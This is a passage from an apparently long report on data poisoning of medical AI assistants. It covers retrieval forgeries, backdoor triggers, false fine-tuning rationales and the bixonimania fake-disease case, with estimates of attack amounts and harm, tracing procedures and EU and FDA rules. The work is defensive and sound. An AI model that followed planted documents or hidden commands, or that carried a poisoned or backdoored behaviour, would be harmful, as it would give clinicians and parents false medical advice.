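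The router relies heavily on the judge, and the worst score fell from 68.2% to 56.0% when the researchers removed the judge's signals. The judge recognised about 93% of the poisoned passages in the data used to develop the router. But an LLM had written those passages, while the clean ones were real PubMed abstracts, so the judge may partly have been distinguishing LLM text from abstracts. The paper argues that if the judge fails to recognise a new attack, the router will fall back towards the direct answer. That seems too optimistic for a forgery that the judge rates as trustworthy, because the exception then skips the safety test and uses the answer based on the supplied material.

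### Screening the answers

A screen on the finished answer can catch false statements from any entry point. The knowledge-graph screen of Alber and colleagues, which caught 91.9% of harmful content, had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall *R* (the share of harmful content caught) with precision *P* (the share of alarms that are correct), so the precision follows:

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

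About four in five alarms in the test were therefore correct. Precision falls when harmful content is rarer, because there are more harmless answers that can trigger false alarms. The size of the drop depends on the false alarm rate, which can't be calculated without knowing what share of the test material was harmful. The table uses two assumed shares, a half and a fifth.

| Share of answers that are harmful in use | Precision if half the test material was harmful | Precision if a fifth was harmful |
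|---|---|---|
| 7% | 23% | 55% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch about 92 of them but also flag between 560 and 2,230 harmless ones. Staff who had to check every flagged answer might soon stop reading carefully. The screen would be more useful if it triggered a second automatic check, or if the hospital limited it to high-risk subjects such as children's medicines.

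The graph needs protection too, because false abstracts can corrupt it. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, describes such an attack. If one false abstract reaches both the graph and the model, the screen may confirm the error. A graph of general medical facts also would not reveal that a genuine laboratory result belongs to another patient, or that a harmless scan is unnecessary.

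Asking a language model to spot bad answers worked poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments on vaccines, drugs and tests. They report that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean responses from malicious ones. If it were wrong 99% of the time, reversing its verdicts would make it almost always right, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised fewer than 1% of the malicious responses. Newer judges may do better than GPT-4, which is now an old model, as the one in Med-TrustRouter did with passages.

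### Tracing a wrong answer to its entry point

When a clinician reports a dangerous answer, the investigator should first save the question, the retrieved passages, the assistant's instructions, any stored memory and the version of every component. The investigator can then change one thing at a time:

1. Ask the same question again without changing anything, several times. Models vary their answers, so the investigator needs to know how often the error occurs.
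2. Switch off retrieval and memory. If the error disappears, return the saved passages one by one to find the one that causes it, then look for copies elsewhere.
3. If the error remains, remove the fixed instructions and examples in the application. An error that disappears at this point came from the prompt.
4. Give the question to the model as it was before fine-tuning, or disconnect the adapter. If the earlier model answers correctly, fine-tuning introduced the error. If it also gives the wrong answer, possible causes are the pretraining data, an altered model file and simple ignorance.
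5. Ask other questions on the same topic and compare the results with unrelated topics. This shows whether the fault is one false fact, one repeated recommendation or a wider loss of ability.
6. Reword the question and remove any unusual strings while keeping the clinical case the same. If the error depends on one string, test that string in other cases, because it may be a trigger.

Repetition matters at every step because a small number of attempts can miss an error. An error that occurs in 20% of attempts has about an 11% chance of not appearing in ten attempts, even if nothing has changed. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

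Catastrophic forgetting can make the results of step 4 misleading, so the investigator should also question a model fine-tuned on clean data. If the developer also used preference training, the investigator needs a saved copy from before that stage. A purely pretrained model may not answer questions properly, so it may be better to compare the probabilities it assigns to the true and false statements.

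If the same false claim is in both the document store and the model's weights, switching off retrieval won't remove the error, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the store is clean. Searching the store for the claim avoids this mistake.

### An invented disease

A fake disease planted online in 2024 showed how hard it can be to trace poisoning from outside. According to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye and skin condition called bixonimania and described it in online posts in March. Over the next two months she uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, which publishes papers before peer review. The work had ethics oversight. She also included obvious jokes, such as thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy.

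Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot described it as relatively rare, and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and suggested seeing an ophthalmologist. The answer engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. ChatGPT named it as a diagnosis for users who had only described symptoms. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* also reports that chatbots presented the disease as real.

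Hindustan Times attributes the errors mainly to the text that models are trained on. But the speed at which the errors appeared makes retrieval more likely for at least some of the systems, because a search engine can find a new page within days, while developers usually need months to train and release a new model. Neither article reports a test with web search switched off, so the entry point is unconfirmed.

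The investigator could run that test first, then question a version of the model from before March 2024. They could also ask about another made-up disease that appears nowhere online. If the chatbot describes that one just as confidently, it may be inventing details from the name alone, and its answer about bixonimania would be weaker evidence of poisoning. The investigator should also check whether Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 appears in the fake papers.

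The wording of the question matters here too. Almost nothing else on the web contained the word "bixonimania", so a search for it would have returned little except the planted texts. A search for sore, itchy eyes would have returned many genuine pages as well. ChatGPT's use of the name in reply to symptoms alone is therefore the more worrying result.

About a month after *Nature* published a feature on the case, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it did not recognise the term. The model may have been replaced, its search changed or the error specifically corrected, but one reply isn't enough to tell which. By then a peer-reviewed paper had also cited one of the fake studies and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper only after *Nature* contacted it. A hospital that had blocked the original preprints could still have retrieved the false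 claim from that paper.

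## Comparing the exposures of one hospital system

A hospital that can't check everything has to decide which entry point to protect first. In this invented example, a hospital's assistant answers 10,000 questions a year from staff and parents. The hospital's technical team downloaded a public base model with 4 billion weights and trained a LoRA adapter on 1,300 examples with short rationales. The assistant also searches the hospital's own guidelines and a nightly feed of open literature.

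| | False facts in pretraining | Backdoor | Repeated bad advice in fine-tuning | Rationale poisoning | False evidence in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Anyone who publishes on the web | A web author or a supplier of training examples | Staff, a contractor or the publisher of a public dataset | The same people, or whoever controls the model that writes the rationales | The author of a paper, or anyone who can add to the library |
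| Access needed | A page that the crawler collects and the filters keep | The same, or the ability to edit training examples | The ability to edit training examples | The ability to edit training examples or the teacher model's output | A document in a source the assistant searches |
| Amount that worked in a test | About 1 million tokens in 100 billion | 250 documents in pretraining | 1,000 examples, all of them harmful | 125 examples among 1,300 correct ones | One to five passages per question |
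| Reach | The topic, in every product built on the base model | Inputs that contain the trigger | Every patient to whom the question applies | The chosen topic, with some damage elsewhere | Questions that fetch the passage |
| Persistence | Until the hospital replaces the base model | Until it replaces the affected model or adapter | Until it discards the adapter | Until it discards the adapter | Until every copy has left the sources and the index |
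| How it shows | More harmful statements, with normal exam scores | Normal answers until the trigger appears | The same advice for very different patients | Lower accuracy, perhaps with fluent false explanations | A wrong answer that follows a retrieved passage |
| How to undo it | Change the base model and fine-tune again | Retrain the adapter, or change the base model if the trigger is there | Remove the examples and retrain the adapter | Remove the examples and retrain the adapter | Delete the document and its copies, then rebuild the index |

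Each amount worked in a particular experiment, and smaller amounts might work too. The amounts can't be compared across a row, because the effort needed to poison a token, a training example or a retrieved passage differs greatly.

### One year of wrong answers

Two of the columns have exam results that allow a rough estimate of harm. In the test set used by Xie and colleagues, 5.3% of the questions mentioned fever. With the same mix, the hospital's assistant would receive 530 questions about fever and 9,470 about other subjects. For each group,

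added wrong answers = number of questions × rise in the error rate

Suppose a contractor adds 125 false rationales about fever to the 1,300 correct examples. In Xie and colleagues' main experiment, the model poisoned this way scored 7.6 points lower on fever and 2.2 points lower elsewhere than a model trained on the correct examples alone:

- 530 × 0.076 ≈ 40 more wrong answers about fever
- 9,470 × 0.022 ≈ 208 more wrong answers about other subjects

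About five-sixths of the added errors fall outside the attacker's topic because the assistant receives 18 times as many questions about other topics. An investigator who reviewed only the fever answers would miss most of these errors. Fever errors would outnumber the others only if fever made up more than 22% of the questions, as it might in a children's emergency department.

Suppose that the training data is clean but the system retrieves a poisoned passage for 1% of questions. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, false evidence lowered accuracy by 52.4 points in systems that simply used it. For every 100 affected questions, that adds about 52 wrong answers. The 1% is an assumption because the experiment skipped the search step, so it didn't measure how often poisoned passages are retrieved.

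These totals are illustrations based on exam scores and don't predict injuries.

The total for rationale poisoning, about 249, is also very uncertain. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 60 to 440, if the two models' answers are treated as independent. Ordinary technical choices can matter as much as the attack. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning on the 1,300 correct examples would add about 98 wrong answers a year compared with the unmodified model, or about 355 with correct rationales of ordinary length. The 1.9-point gap between the unmodified model's two baseline scores on non-fever questions equals 180 answers a year.

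### Assumptions that change the ranking

In the starting case, rationale poisoning causes almost five times as many errors as poisoned retrieval. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Added errors from rationale poisoning | Added errors from poisoned retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 249 | 52 |
| The contractor plants 63 examples instead of 125 | 113 | 52 |
| The passages do only as much damage as they did to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 249 | 32 |
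| 5% of questions fetch a poisoned passage | 249 | 262 |
| Only fever answers count, and every planted passage is about fever | 40 | 52 |
| The hospital replaces the adapter after two months | 41 | 52 |
| The hospital deletes the passages after four weeks | 249 | 4 |
| The base model has 1.7 billion weights | About 0 | 52 |

The two attacks cause the same total number of errors when the system retrieves poisoned text for 4.7% of questions. An open web search might exceed that rate on an obscure subject, while a well-kept guideline library should stay far below it. If the attacker cares only about fever, poisoning retrieval does more damage even at 1%, because all its errors fall on the chosen topic.

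How the assistant uses retrieved passages matters more than most of these assumptions. The October benchmark included two methods that make the model examine the passages. InstructRAG has it explain how they support an answer, and Astute RAG has it reconcile them with what it learned in training. On the MedQA items with false evidence, both methods scored higher than the same model without retrieval, so the 52 errors might fall to none. On the harder MedReason items, they lost about 4 and 8 points, which would mean about 4 and 8 wrong answers per 100 affected questions, though that test had only 85 questions. An older method, Chain-of-Note, lost 21 points on the MedQA items, so error rates could vary widely among systems whose vendors say they "check their sources".

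The last row of the table is the least certain because it combines a fine-tuning result for a small model with a retrieval result for larger ones, and small models may handle false evidence worse.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. The extra errors from rationale poisoning might be scattered and mostly harmless, while a forged guideline could produce the same dangerous dose every time. If an error from a planted passage is on average five times as serious as one from rationale poisoning, retrieval deserves higher priority even in the starting case.

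### Why published success rates don't settle the order

Ranking the attacks by their published results would be simpler, and would make retrieval look about twenty times as dangerous as pretraining. Zou and colleagues' planted passages succeeded on up to 99% of questions, the backdoor in the mortality model worked on about 90% of triggered cases, and the dangerous drug combination appeared in 60% of the poisoned GPT-4o's answers. Misinformation in pretraining raised harmful output by about five percentage points.

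But the percentages describe different conditions. Zou and colleagues counted only questions for which they had planted five passages. The backdoor figure covers only inputs containing the trigger, and a hospital might go a year without receiving one. The GPT-4o figure comes from a model trained on only harmful answers, and the pretraining figure comes from a model that only completed unfinished sentences.

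The studies also define success differently. Zou and colleagues required the specific wrong answer they had chosen, whereas Xie and colleagues counted any wrong answer. The result from Xie and colleagues can be reported as a fall of 8.2 points from the original model, a fall of 7.6 points from the cleanly trained one, or a loss of nearly 10% of the cleanly trained model's correct answers. Ranking the attacks directly would require the same model, questions, baseline and definition of success for each, and a common measure of the attacker's effort.

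The studies show what each attack depends on, so an assessor can use them to decide which facts about a system to find out first, such as who edits the training set or how many passages reach the model.

### Different operators, different priorities

The training examples are probably the invented hospital's first priority. There are few enough for clinicians to read all of them, and an undetected fault affects every answer until the team replaces the adapter. The literature feed comes next, followed by the hospital's own guidelines. The base model comes last only because the hospital can do little about it beyond choosing a publisher and checking the file.

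A vendor that trains its own model has more to protect. If it sold this example's poisoned model to 50 similar hospitals, the 249 errors a year would become more than 12,000. It should give first priority to the fine-tuning and preference data, including rationales bought from or generated by someone else, then to the specialist text used for continued pretraining. General web text comes third, with extra attention to subjects with little correct text. Xie and colleagues suggest that most public medical services can avoid poisoning by carefully curating their large private databases. That is plausible for data whose origin the vendor knows, but a large private collection may still contain contractors' work and model-written explanations that nobody has read closely.

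For a hospital that buys a finished assistant and only adds documents, retrieval becomes the top concern because it is the one entry point the hospital controls, and a single document can be enough to poison it. The hospital can manage the risk from the model's training mainly through its contract and its own tests. Patil and colleagues recommend that buyers require documentation of the model, notice of updates, evidence of performance and a way to investigate incidents. They also want hospitals to set stop criteria before release and to validate the system again whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval database changes. A full evaluation every morning isn't feasible for a nightly feed, but running a short, fixed set of high-risk questions after each update would be a workable substitute.

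Patil and colleagues think hidden commands in retrieved documents are often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data for systems that search or act. The danger grows with what the assistant is allowed to do without human approval. A false guideline is less dangerous when the assistant only drafts text for a doctor to approve than when it can place orders itself, so limiting the assistant's permissions reduces the harm from every exposure in the table.

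A public chatbot with web search faces the widest group of attackers, because anyone can publish a page. Open-web retrieval is therefore its greatest exposure, especially for rare terms that few genuine pages mention. Pretraining is second, since the same pages may enter a later model's training data. Tampering with fine-tuning data requires access that most outsiders lack, unless the operator trains on users' ratings.

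Hospitals do not control such chatbots, though Patil and colleagues believe they account for the largest share of medical LLM use. A clinician can still ask what advice the family got from a chatbot, and should do so before assuming that a parent who gave aspirin misread the package.

### Who is responsible for each entry point

Different organisations control different parts of the system's data, and they may never deal with one another. The base model's developer selects the pretraining text. In this case the hospital fine-tunes the model, so it decides which examples to accept. The hospital also approves its guidelines and chooses its literature feeds, but journals and preprint servers decide what those feeds contain.

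The EU AI Act assigns most technical duties for a high-risk system to its provider, the organisation that develops it or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. A hospital that builds an assistant and puts it into service under its own name can be a provider as well as a user, so these duties may fall on the hospital rather than on the company that published the base model.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, so it probably doesn't cover a 4-billion-parameter base model.

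### The poisoning clause in Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data set (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning).

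A contractor's false rationales clearly fall under the first term, and a base model altered before the hospital fine-tuned it falls under the second. A forged guideline in the document store fits neither. It might count as an input designed to make the model err, which the clause also lists, or fall under the general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Both readings seem reasonable, but the clause doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves while answering, so a hospital should ask the provider whether its Article 15 measures cover retrieval sources.

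Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. That would give a hospital a baseline to test against.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
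- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I, including the laws on medical devices.

Device makers had hoped for more than a delay. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from their trade association MedTech Europe, reports that industrial AI applications were exempted but medical devices were not. Team-NB, which represents bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, also concludes that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

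By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Article 15 in those cases. Systems placed on the market or put into service before the relevant start date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so a hospital assistant launched in 2027 and left unchanged could remain exempt for years. It isn't clear whether retraining a poisoned model on clean data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, which could again change how the assistant is regulated.

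### FDA rules and guidance

In the United States, the first question is whether the assistant is a medical device. Patil and colleagues explain that the 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but that this test is hard to apply to an LLM whose internal reasoning nobody can fully inspect. Much hospital software may therefore have an unclear regulatory status, with local governance as the main safeguard. An assistant that answers parents directly fits the exemption poorly, because no clinician reviews its answers before parents act on them.

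For software that does count as a device, the most relevant guidance is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*, the guidance lists data poisoning among the threats to such devices and defines it as deliberately injecting inauthentic or maliciously modified data. That definition is broad enough to cover a forged guideline as well as a false training example. But the FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025, and in July 2026 its website still marked it "Not for implementation".

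The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance is final, and the version issued in February (FDA, 2026) covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) describes its recommendations as non-binding, but the statute behind part of the guidance binds manufacturers. In 2022 Congress set premarket requirements for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Many AI-enabled devices are likely to meet that definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

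Repairing a poisoned device can raise a regulatory question because retraining changes a product that the FDA has already authorised. A manufacturer can prepare by including a predetermined change control plan in its application, which describes future modifications and how the manufacturer will validate them. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that an authorised plan can speed up later updates if the company carries them out exactly as described. A vendor could use the plan to specify how it would remove suspect examples, retrain the model and test it topic by topic. Patil and colleagues caution that the FDA developed its guidance on these plans mainly for conventional machine learning and that it doesn't yet fully address generative systems.
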